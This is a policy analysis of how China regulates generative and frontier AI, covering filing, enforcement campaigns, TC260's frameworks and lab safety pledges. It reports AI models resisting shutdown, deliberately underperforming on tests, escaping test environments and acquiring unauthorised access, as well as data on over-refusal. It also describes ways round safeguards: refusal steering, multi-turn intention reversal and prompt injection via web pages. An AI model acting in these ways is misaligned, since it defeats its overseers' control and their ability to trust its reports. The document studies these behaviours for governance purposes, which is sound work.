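The rules for AI companions show that the CAC can write more precise triggers. Providers of human-like companions must assess safety before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Audience size is a sensible trigger for assessing emotional dependence or the spread of rumours, but it would be a poor one for frontier risks, because a single skilled user may be enough to cause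 a disaster. Training compute or a score on a hacking test would be a more useful trigger for those risks, but the filing rules use neither.

### How enforcement campaigns work

Between filings, the CAC relies on inspections and on campaigns, in which every province works on the same problems for several months. Under the Interim Measures, companies must cooperate with inspectors and explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and the police can handle crimes. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, says that unfiled services are most at risk of removal if they have many users or produce illegal content. It also reports that the founder of a companion app, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content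 that its AI generated.

The 2026 campaign began in April, and its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. By early July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, such as websites, apps and agents, and removed over 6 million pieces of content, according to a CAC notice published by Xinhua. They also took down nine open-source datasets. In Beijing, officials combined companies' own checks with patrols, technical screening and tips from the public, while officials in Guangdong made inspection visits and summoned companies for warnings.

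App stores do some of the enforcement. Huawei's store added a check for filing and labels, and in the second phase Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also tested apps they already carried. So a small developer that doesn't file may lose most of its customers even if officials don't know about it.

The second phase, which began in July, targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and fake accounts. Xinhua reported in September that officials and platforms had removed another 5.61 million items and punished 49,000 accounts. The cases the CAC publicised included invented disaster footage, fake videos of celebrities and vulgar AI versions of classic novels, but none involved cyberattacks or biological weapons.

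If officials measure a campaign by the number of items removed, it will miss dangerous capabilities even if the people running it care about severe risks, because those capabilities leave nothing online to remove.

One duty in the Interim Measures could still help. A provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must act, for example by suspending the account, and must keep records and report to the authorities. This would apply to someone using a chatbot to write malware. American and European researchers have long discussed how labs should report such misuse, and China already requires reporting by law. But the duty begins only when the provider discovers the activity, so a lab that doesn't monitor for malware has little to report.

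### Whether content work helps or displaces frontier safety

A lab with a filed chatbot already has much of what it needs to watch for severe misuse. It has classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers, staff who follow up on problems, and records of its tests. Under the standard, labs should also check models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), watch for attacks on the model, and keep training systems separate from those that serve the public. A lab could train the same kind of classifier on different examples to detect users who want help with a pathogen. It would need a biologist to choose the examples, because experience removing political rumours doesn't qualify someone to do so.

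Some labs appear to extend their filters in this way. In its July notice, the CAC praised MiniMax for promptly blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. It also described a system at Zhipu that rechecks long conversations in which a user's intention reverses partway through, a common way of getting around refusals. The CAC gave no test results, and it had an interest in showing that its campaign worked. But the notice shows that a lab can earn official credit for blocking malware.

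Chinese models have a mixed record in tests based on Chinese risk lists. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) used a list with five areas and 31 categories, the same numbers as in the official list. Models answered multiple-choice questions about which content was risky, and then faced risky questions that they should refuse. Performance varied by area, and every model had considerable room to improve. The results are more than two years old, but they came after the filing system began, so filing had not brought all models to a high standard by then.

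*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested newer models and measured how many of the answers to risky questions that its reference labels counted as safe were refusals. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the share was 70.7 percent on violence and terrorism, 70.2 percent on illegal activities and 77.7 percent on sexual or vulgar content. MiniMax-M2.5 also relied heavily on refusals, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did so less. Qwen's safe answers were therefore mostly refusals in areas well beyond politics, though these figures don't show how often each model was safe. The study also found that the AI judges used to grade answers can make mistakes, for example when an adversarial request involves translation. Labs may use similar software for half of the answer tests in the standard.

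A model can refuse many requests without providing strong protection. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request was about China. In another experiment, they were more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests involving political opinions, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. This closely matches scholars' finding that Chinese censorship targets collective action more than criticism.

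Labs can build specific official concerns into a model, through training, data filtering or other means. But the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. This may not matter to a censor, because making information harder to reach deters most people, but a safeguard against biological weapons has to stop the few who persist. If labs reused their political safeguards against weapons, they would be protected against casual users but rather little against experts.

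Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals, since Chinese and American models also differ in training data and design. The overall gap in political refusals between the two countries' models also depended on which models they included. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Across the models it tested, questions about China and Russia drew the most refusals, and an 8-billion-parameter version of the American model Llama was the most inclined to refuse outright. Refusal rates seemed to depend on developers' safety methods, not model size.

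Models also appear to refuse political questions and harmful requests through largely separate mechanisms. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a way to switch off Chinese models' refusals on political subjects. The best version still scored 99 percent for safety on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. If a single mechanism produced both kinds of refusal, removing the political kind should have weakened the other. A lab therefore can't expect political training to make a model refuse requests for help with weapons, but it could loosen the political limits without making the model more dangerous.

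The claim that content work uses up the safety budget is harder to check, because labs don't publish separate figures for content work and safety work. The tests are cheap. If a person needs two minutes to judge an answer and one minute to judge a piece of training data, manually checking 1,000 answers, 600 refusals and 4,000 data items takes about 120 hours, or three weeks for one employee. The ongoing work costs more. A lab has to update its keywords every week, have someone review every safety label, and employ enough monitors for the size of its service. It may also have to retrain the model after each round of official testing.

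The training data rules may be the most expensive to meet. In 2024 Alibaba asked regulators to avoid excessive control of training data and to put more of the restrictions on output. Such costs would burden a start-up much more than Alibaba, since even a small service needs a list of 10,000 keywords.

Even a rich lab has reason to put content first. In the earlier hypothetical, each day's lead was worth 3 million yuan. If officials are dissatisfied with a model's political answers and retesting takes another month, the lab loses 90 million yuan. It would therefore pay up to 45 million to eliminate a 50% chance of that delay. The same lab would skip a ten-day frontier test because officials won't delay a launch if the test hasn't been done. Cutting the content budget wouldn't change that decision, since the frontier test would still cost more than it brought in.

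Content work probably takes time and attention away from frontier safety. Labs have few managers who sign the self-assessment, few engineers who know how to retrain a model's refusals, and little time just before a launch. A lab's safety team may spend that time on whatever officials will ask about, just as a mayor works on whatever superiors measure. This effect should be strongest at small labs, where one team handles both content and frontier safety.

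Filing may also teach labs to treat a dangerous-capability evaluation as paperwork, with questions chosen so that the model passes. For filing, labs write their own test questions, grade their models' answers and send the results to officials, who keep them secret. According to industry insiders cited by Bit Wise, almost no developer had hired an outside agency to do the tests. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden training data and conceal it. In a note to their translation of the 2025 standard, CSET's editors wonder how enforceable its stricter rules are, given the fierce competition and the pace of new models.

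There is thus better evidence that content work provides useful equipment and routines than that it builds expertise, and better evidence that it draws attention away from other safety work than that it draws away money. The filing system's most useful contribution may be the access it gives the regulator to models before launch. Bit Wise noted that a government able to hold back a chatbot over its politics could use the same power against frontier risks. The CAC could ask the strongest developers to add the results of an outside dangerous-capability evaluation to the documents they already send. Provincial offices would only have to refuse applications without these results, not run the evaluation themselves. But the CAC would need specialists who could recognise a weak evaluation.

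## Central guidance on frontier risks

TC260 left deceptive AI and weapons out of its draft content standard, but four months later it covered them in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It has published a new version of the framework every September since, with growing attention to frontier risks. No version is legally binding.

### Three versions of the Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. It included the risk that a future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. In *AI Safety in China #17* (2024), Concordia AI called this a substantial treatment of frontier risks.

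The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, refined the list of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpret it as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

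TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It drafted the framework under the CAC's guidance with two bodies close to the regulator, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework pays more attention to agents than earlier versions, and some of its warnings describe things that models have already done. The table lists its main frontier risks.

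| Risk | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Models changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task |
| Hiding abilities | Models recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done |
| Escaping a test | Models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores |
| Taking access | A model acquires system permissions and outside resources without authorisation |
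| Spread of attack skills | People with little expertise order complex cyberattacks in ordinary language |
| Autonomous cyberattack | An agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack a system, possibly causing widespread damage without warning |
| Self-improvement | AI improves itself faster than people can foresee or control |
| Removed safeguards | Users strip the protections from an open model, and the developer can't repair every copy |

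TC260 takes its examples of AI systems resisting shutdown, hiding abilities and escaping tests from industry reports and doesn't name a lab or model, so no Chinese developer has to account for them. The committee also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A lab that helps replace American chips can therefore claim to be improving safety as the Framework uses the term.

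The Framework's opening principle gives development and safety equal weight. It then makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). All three phrases come from the 2024 version, so the official priorities have stayed the same while the list of dangers has grown. Officials can quote the principle to support either a quick launch or a test. On catastrophic risks, the same passage promises only to study norms that everyone could agree on.

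### Xi's speech

In *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of his July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He ends the Chinese version, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (习, 2026), by arguing that the faster AI develops, the sooner measures against loss of control must improve.

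Two months later, TC260 copied Xi's sentence about human control almost word for word into Framework 3.0. The idea had probably passed from TC260 to Xi first, because Framework 2.0 already included preventing loss of control among its principles. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Chinese groups had raised such issues and gotten some attention from the leadership. The speaker thought officials had the subject on their agenda as of spring 2026 but had not made up their minds about it.

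Specialists in DigiChina's forum thought the speech mattered. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave AI risks a prominent place, whereas leaders had usually mentioned safety briefly near the end. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies could release. Both were drawing inferences from the speech, and Lu added that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

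A signal can change a lab's decision before any rule exists. In the earlier hypothetical, a ten-day outside test cost 34 million yuan and brought 20 million in benefits. Suppose Xi's speech convinces the lab that testing has a 30 percent chance of becoming compulsory within a year, in which case already having experienced testers would save it 20 million. This adds 6 million to the test's expected benefits, which are still 8 million below its cost. If the lab thought compulsory testing was 80 percent likely, the added benefit would be 16 million, and it would run the test now.

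### Why none of this binds a lab

The official texts that discuss frontier risks most fully have the least legal force.

| Text | Frontier risks | What a lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Described in detail | Nothing |
| Xi's speech (2026) | Loss of control and misuse | Nothing directly, though officials may act on it |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (in force 2026) | None by name | Nothing new |
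| National content standard (2025) | None among its 31 risks | Follow it in practice to get a model accepted |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | None by name | Assess and file a public service before launch |

The Framework is guidance from a standards committee and carries no penalties. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is "not mandatory", but expected regulators to use it as a benchmark. A court might do the same. If a lab is liable only when it is at fault, a victim's lawyer could argue that it was at fault because it ignored a danger described in a government-backed document.

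The Cybersecurity Law has legal force, but its AI clause mostly assigns tasks to the state, such as supporting research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring. These tasks place no obligations on labs. Concordia AI reads the clause as a policy signal and notes that it doesn't address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

TC260 could turn the Framework into more detailed standards, which the CAC could then use in filing. Progress has been slow. In January 2025, the committee published a plan for standards to implement the first Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reports that the first national standards on AI security, finished that spring, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. TC260's guidelines on emergency response, issued that September, grade AI incidents and set out how to respond,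 but they don't explicitly address frontier risks either.

In March 2026, TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety. TC260 had previously handled AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the group's chair, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted countries to explore recognising one another's test results, which could spare a lab from repeating an evaluation abroad.

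Days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026: grading the security of AI applications, measuring companies' security maturity, human-like companions, agents, guardrails and data protection. Dangerous-capability evaluations were not a separate priority, though the work on agents could cover some frontier risks. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260's 90-page report on agents concentrates on leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, but also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

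### The postponed AI law

A comprehensive AI law could impose the duties that the Framework only recommends. The State Council included a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Legislators instead added AI provisions to existing laws, which let them deal with one problem at a time. The planning ministry revived the project in November 2026 by promising to speed up comprehensive legislation, but that promise does not give labs a deadline for compliance.

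Legal scholars have continued to draft AI legislation. In spring 2026, a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined ten changes for the fourth version of its model AI law. The changes would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life and take technical measures to prevent catastrophes, and would extend these duties to AI agents. Scholars associated with the China University of Political Science and Law also called for standards on frontier safety, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

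These drafts have no official status. Concordia AI sees the drafts' content and the membership of the drafting groups converging, and thinks this makes an eventual law more likely to cover extreme risks. That seems right, since legislators would already have wording to use. But the scholars don't have to negotiate with the ministries and companies that would bear the costs, so legislators might remove the strictest duties.

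It is also unclear which agency would enforce such duties. The CAC controls launches, the industry ministry oversees a leading testing institute, the planning ministry directs investment and the police handle crimes. WG9's four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, the industry ministry's institute, a police research institute and a national security-testing centre. These bodies can agree on a standard in WG9, but the working group can't decide which agency's inspectors may demand access to a model.

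The agencies can move quickly when a danger is already visible. In early 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, the emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. TC260 drafted guidance on installing and removing the software. The agencies needed no new law or lead agency to warn users. Ministries with different goals would find it harder to agree on a compulsory test, because it might delay a lab's launch, which a warning doesn't do.

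### What scientists and officials write about

Some prominent Chinese scientists discuss frontier risks openly. According to Concordia AI, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University warned in a lecture published in March 2026 that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium. He also thought deception by models was becoming a more prominent problem.

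Scientists and technical institutes contribute to TC260's work, so they can put their concerns into a document that carries the state's authority but commits no ministry to act. The CAC has also given such concerns a platform at its World Internet Conference. A report published there, co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, describes risks to "even human survival", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

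Officials may be coming to share the scientists' concerns. In September 2026, the CAC drew attention to loss of control and the biological risks of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. But officials who take these risks seriously may still prefer voluntary measures.

### Whether control follows confidence

Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describe a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels weak. This fits events up to 2023 fairly well. The campaign against Ant, Alibaba and Didi came in 2020 and 2021, after China had recovered early from the first shock of the pandemic. By 2023, the economy was struggling and ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese labs were. The CAC's final rules for generative AI that year were milder than its first draft.

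Since early 2025, China's AI labs have been strong while its economy has been weak. Government control over AI should have loosened if economic weakness had more influence on policy, and tightened if confidence in China's technology did.

The evidence is mixed. In 2025 the State Council left the AI law out of its plan and set ambitious targets for adoption, while TC260 strengthened its warnings about loss of control. In 2026 the authorities acted against thousands of unfiled or poorly filtered products, regulated AI companions and introduced export controls on AI, but they didn't require labs to test for dangerous capabilities, and frontier safety measures remained voluntary.

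Technological confidence explains the change in official language better than the economy does. Lu argues that when Chinese models were weak, Beijing saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, leaders have more reason to address it and to show other countries that they share the concern. But officials may also be responding to the technology itself, since agents that can attack computer systems would worry any government, confident or not. The cycle has turned too few times since 2017 to separate these explanations. Binding rules on frontier AI during a continued economic slump would be evidence against the view that China tightens control only when its economy is strong.

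In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed calls by American AI leaders for slower development as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). On his visit to Washington later that month, Xi again called for human control of AI. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. A Chinese lab could reasonably conclude that officials will welcome safety work even if it is expensive, but not if it delays development.

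### The state-linked testers

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is one of the country's most prominent safety testers. Its first AI Safety Benchmark, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models.

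In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, which adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for particular settings, such as energy and finance. The first results that year covered agents that run on users' own devices, which seldom produced harmful content, though many didn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is evidence that passing a content test doesn't make an agent safe. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and CAICT had not made clear when it would publish results for all the frontier risks.

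CAICT usually doesn't name the models in its published results, which removes much of a lab's reason to improve. In the earlier hypothetical, 17 million of the 20 million yuan in benefits came from foreign customers and reputation. Customers and the public can't reward a lab for a result they can't connect to its model. The remaining 3 million came from official goodwill, which a lab could still earn if CAICT showed the ministry results that named the models.

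Anonymity can help testing, because a lab may give a tester better access, or agree to a harder test, if a poor result won't embarrass it. CAICT could keep this benefit by giving each lab a few months to fix a problem before publishing the lab's name. It could also publish names only for models already on the market, so labs could still have models tested privately during development.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has a more international role. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing institutions, not a new government laboratory with its own inspectors. Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace its origins to prominent Chinese AI thinkers and expect it to face substantial challenges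 at home (*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, 2025).

CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it can't compel Chinese labs to hand over their models. Even its international role is uncertain, because Geopolitechs expected the new world AI organisation in Shanghai to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. An organisation with dozens of member countries may be more useful for diplomacy, but its members would probably struggle to agree on intrusive tests of the host country's labs.

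### Requiring safety frameworks through filing

One proposal is for the CAC to require the strongest developers to include a frontier safety framework in their filing. The framework would name the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, which officials could then compare with later test results. The CAC could make this change before the legislature passes an AI law, just as it added model filing to the procedure without waiting for a new law.

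TC260 could write a standard for these frameworks, and provincial offices could refuse applications that didn't meet it. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who helped write the Framework, describes the envisioned system of checks as a combination of self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators.

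Spot checks would not have to be frequent. Suppose a lab can run its evaluation during the filing wait for 4 million yuan, with no delay to the launch. If a spot check finds that it skipped the evaluation, the CAC suspends the service for a month, which costs the lab 90 million. Skipping the evaluation is a bad bet when

p × 90 > 4,

where p is the chance of being caught. That chance has to be only about 4.4 percent. If a check catches half of the labs that cheat, the CAC would have to check about one model in eleven.

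The calculation depends on the CAC having found specialists who can recognise a poor evaluation. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at one of the CAC's technical centres, told state media that China urgently needed routine professional testing to find poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of guardrails. Testing whether a model could help a biologist make a weapon requires different specialists. The CAC could borrow some from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but CAICT answers to another ministry and the laboratory develops competing models.

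The legal basis is also narrow. Filing applies to public services in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A lab could object that biological weapons risk is unrelated to either, though it would be unwise to press the objection while awaiting the CAC's approval. The requirement would still miss models that a lab uses only internally or offers only abroad, and most new versions of models already on the list. The CAC could require a new filing when a model crosses a capability threshold. Framework 3.0 offers a starting point because it grades risks partly by a system's capability, but someone would still have to set a numerical threshold.

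Provincial offices might resist a requirement that slowed filing, since their cities compete on speed. The CAC could limit the requirement to the few labs that train the strongest models, which would leave most of the 1,245 filed services unaffected. But those labs include the national champions, and officials who treat innovation as the first priority will be most reluctant to hold them back.

A lab could also comply on paper by setting its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. Outsiders might notice this, but the CAC doesn't publish what companies file. For outsiders to check, the CAC would have to make labs publish their frameworks and report which thresholds each new model had reached.

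## The safety commitments Chinese labs have signed

Since 2024, some Chinese labs have signed several sets of public safety commitments that go beyond what the CAC requires. One set requires signatories to publish a frontier safety framework. Labs face no penalty for breaking any of these commitments.

### From Seoul to Shanghai

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, test their models against them, and decide in advance what to do if a model came close to one. They agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a framework explaining its approach before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

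Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but that only Zhipu signed there. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic version. On 24 December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a body guided by the industry ministry, announced AI Safety Commitments with 17 signatories. The signatories included at least six of the nine leading labs: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. The ministry's think tank, CAICT, then asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety frameworks.

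The AIIA and CAICT released a revised version of the commitments at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, this time with the backing of CnAISDA, the coalition of Chinese safety institutions. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that five companies joined the original 17. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, none of which is a leading AI lab.

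AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. This description seems to conflict with Concordia AI's account, since DeepSeek was one of the original 17 signatories. Both accounts could be right if the sponsors kept the earlier signatories on their list and DeepSeek didn't sign again. In that case, DeepSeek's 2024 promises would still stand.

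| Duty | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | AIIA, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure | Publish a framework and report models' capabilities and limits | Be more transparent and allow outside oversight | Unchanged |
| Thresholds for severe risks | Yes, with a halt as the last resort | Not among the six duties | Not among the seven duties |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed | Unchanged |
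| Frontier risks | The main subject | Research, especially on agents and robots | Prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk settings |
| International exchange | Share information | Not a separate duty | Take part in global dialogues and share good practice |

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because some of the wording is identical. He suggests that the Chinese drafters may have left out red lines because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Another explanation is commercial. Red lines are the only promise that could later force a lab to delay a launch, so they are the most expensive to keep.

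The 2025 revision is slightly stronger on frontier risks because signatories now promise to prevent them as well as research them. But it doesn't define these risks, and it drops the earlier references to agents and robots. A lab that tested only for fraud could truthfully say it was keeping the sixth promise.

*AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents in early February 2026, in an effort again led by the AIIA. When the OpenClaw agent spread through China that spring, the AIIA collected good practices from cloud providers and ran its own security tests, whereas CAICT had relied in 2025 on what companies chose to report.

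### What the labs did next

After CAICT asked companies for details, it worked with the AIIA to publish short summaries of 43 common practices on a website. Concordia AI found them rather generic and of little help in understanding what any particular company does. CAICT may have received more detail than it published, in which case the industry ministry could know which labs take their promises seriously.

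The Seoul commitments are easier to check because anyone can see whether a lab has published a framework. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Zhipu still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, nearly 16 months after the Paris summit, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they had not made the Seoul commitments.

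None of the nine leading Chinese labs is known to have published a frontier safety framework by late 2026. The evidence is firm for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek up to June. It is older for MiniMax and more limited for Baidu, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent, which the index doesn't cover. ByteDance said in October that it was building a comprehensive safety framework, but outsiders can't learn from that plan what would make the lab stop.

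American labs have published safety frameworks and then weakened them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Chinese labs face the same competitive pressure. But while anyone can spot a weakened commitment by comparing two versions of a published framework, outsiders can't make that comparison when a Chinese lab quietly lowers its internal standards.

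### How the Shanghai AI Laboratory sets its thresholds

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks comes from a state-backed institute. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written as a guideline for any developer of general-purpose models. It covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
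- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Developers are to set two kinds of threshold for these dangers. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a yellow line is an early warning at a lower level. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, between the two lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

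Evaluators decide where a model falls by considering its abilities together with where it will run and who or what might cause the harm. The same knowledge of pathogens is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only a few vetted hospitals can use.

The yellow line is useful because models can improve a lot between releases. Suppose a lab sets its red line at 80 percent on a test of hacking skill, and its models score 22, 45 and 90 percent in three successive releases. If it watched only the red line, it would have no warning before the third model crossed it. With a yellow line at 40 percent, it would have started strengthening its safeguards one release earlier.

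The framework grew out of what the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in step with capability. A planning ministry official praised the idea at the 2025 conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. The laboratory and Concordia AI also tested 18 leading models against the thresholds. AI Frontiers notes that they used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute and considers the work a significant step forward, though China's testing remained far less developed than that of the United States and Britain.

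Because the framework is public, other labs could write their own with less work by adopting its list of dangers and adjusting the thresholds. But the laboratory can't make other developers stop when their models cross a red line. The laboratory's own commitment is also easier to keep than Alibaba's would be, since a state-backed institute loses less than a company does by holding back a model.

### Why a lab signs, and why it might not

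In the earlier hypothetical, a ten-day outside test cost a lab 34 million yuan and brought 20 million in benefits. Suppose that signing a pledge to run such tests costs 0.5 million yuan in staff time, causes no delay and earns 3 million in official goodwill. The lab then signs the pledge because it gains 2.5 million by doing so, but skips the test because running it would lose 14 million.

Stricter checks might only lead this lab not to sign. Suppose a lab caught breaking its promise loses 40 million yuan worth of reputation and official favour. If the chance of being caught is above about 6 percent, the expected loss is more than the 2.5 million yuan the lab gains by signing without running the test. But signing and running the test would leave it 11.5 million yuan worse off than not signing, so it would rather not sign.

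Officials could get the lab to test by combining checks with pressure to sign. Refusing to sign would have to cost the lab more than 11.5 million yuan, and if it signed and didn't test, its chance of being caught would have to be above 35 percent. Labs may feel some pressure to sign the Chinese pledges because the industry ministry backs them, but there has been little checking of whether labs keep them.

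Signing also gives a company a chance to influence future rules. Singer points out that AIIA working groups made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that this work became a foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A lab that expects the same to happen again would want to help draft the commitments while they're still voluntary. It might also use that role to keep thresholds out.

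Who sponsors a pledge may matter as much as the duties in it. Singer argues that ideas about governance last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots, and that the AIIA's link to the industry ministry gave its pledge particular weight. A lab could expect less official goodwill from signing the Seoul commitments, which two foreign governments had organised. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent stayed out of the Seoul commitments and later signed the AIIA pledge. But the AIIA pledge also had no thresholds, so their choice doesn't show whether they preferred its sponsor or its weaker duties.

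There is no known public explanation for DeepSeek's absence in July 2025. The lab was already a national champion, so it may have expected another signature to do little for its standing. It may also have wanted to avoid promises that a victim's lawyer could later use to show that it was at fault. Or it may have seen no point in signing nearly the same text twice.

### Safety teams and founders' letters

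Hiring safety researchers is a more expensive commitment for a lab than signing a pledge. *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (Yicai Global, 13 October 2026) reported that ByteDance's research team, Seed, would set up a department for alignment and preparedness. According to an internal email, the department will write specifications for how models should behave, assess their safety, train them to act as intended and monitor risks. It will also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and work with outside evaluators.

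Seed then advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). That promise is substantial because Chinese labs are short of chips. Seed also said it would seek independent testing.

ByteDance's stated reason fits the rule about private benefit. It said that safety and alignment would determine whether models could be deployed at scale. Companies will hesitate to give an AI agent access to their email and bank accounts if it might misuse them, so making agents reliable should bring in customers. Customers have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help make a nerve agent, so ByteDance's work on such dangers will better show how far it goes beyond what the market rewards.

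The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called Seed the first frontier lab in China to have a separate department of this kind. Other labs already had safety staff. The Future of Life Institute says that Zhipu and Alibaba have dedicated teams, and that Alibaba divides the work between its Qwen model team and its company-wide security team. Concordia AI reported in an October 2026 brief that DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in training without doing the task as intended.

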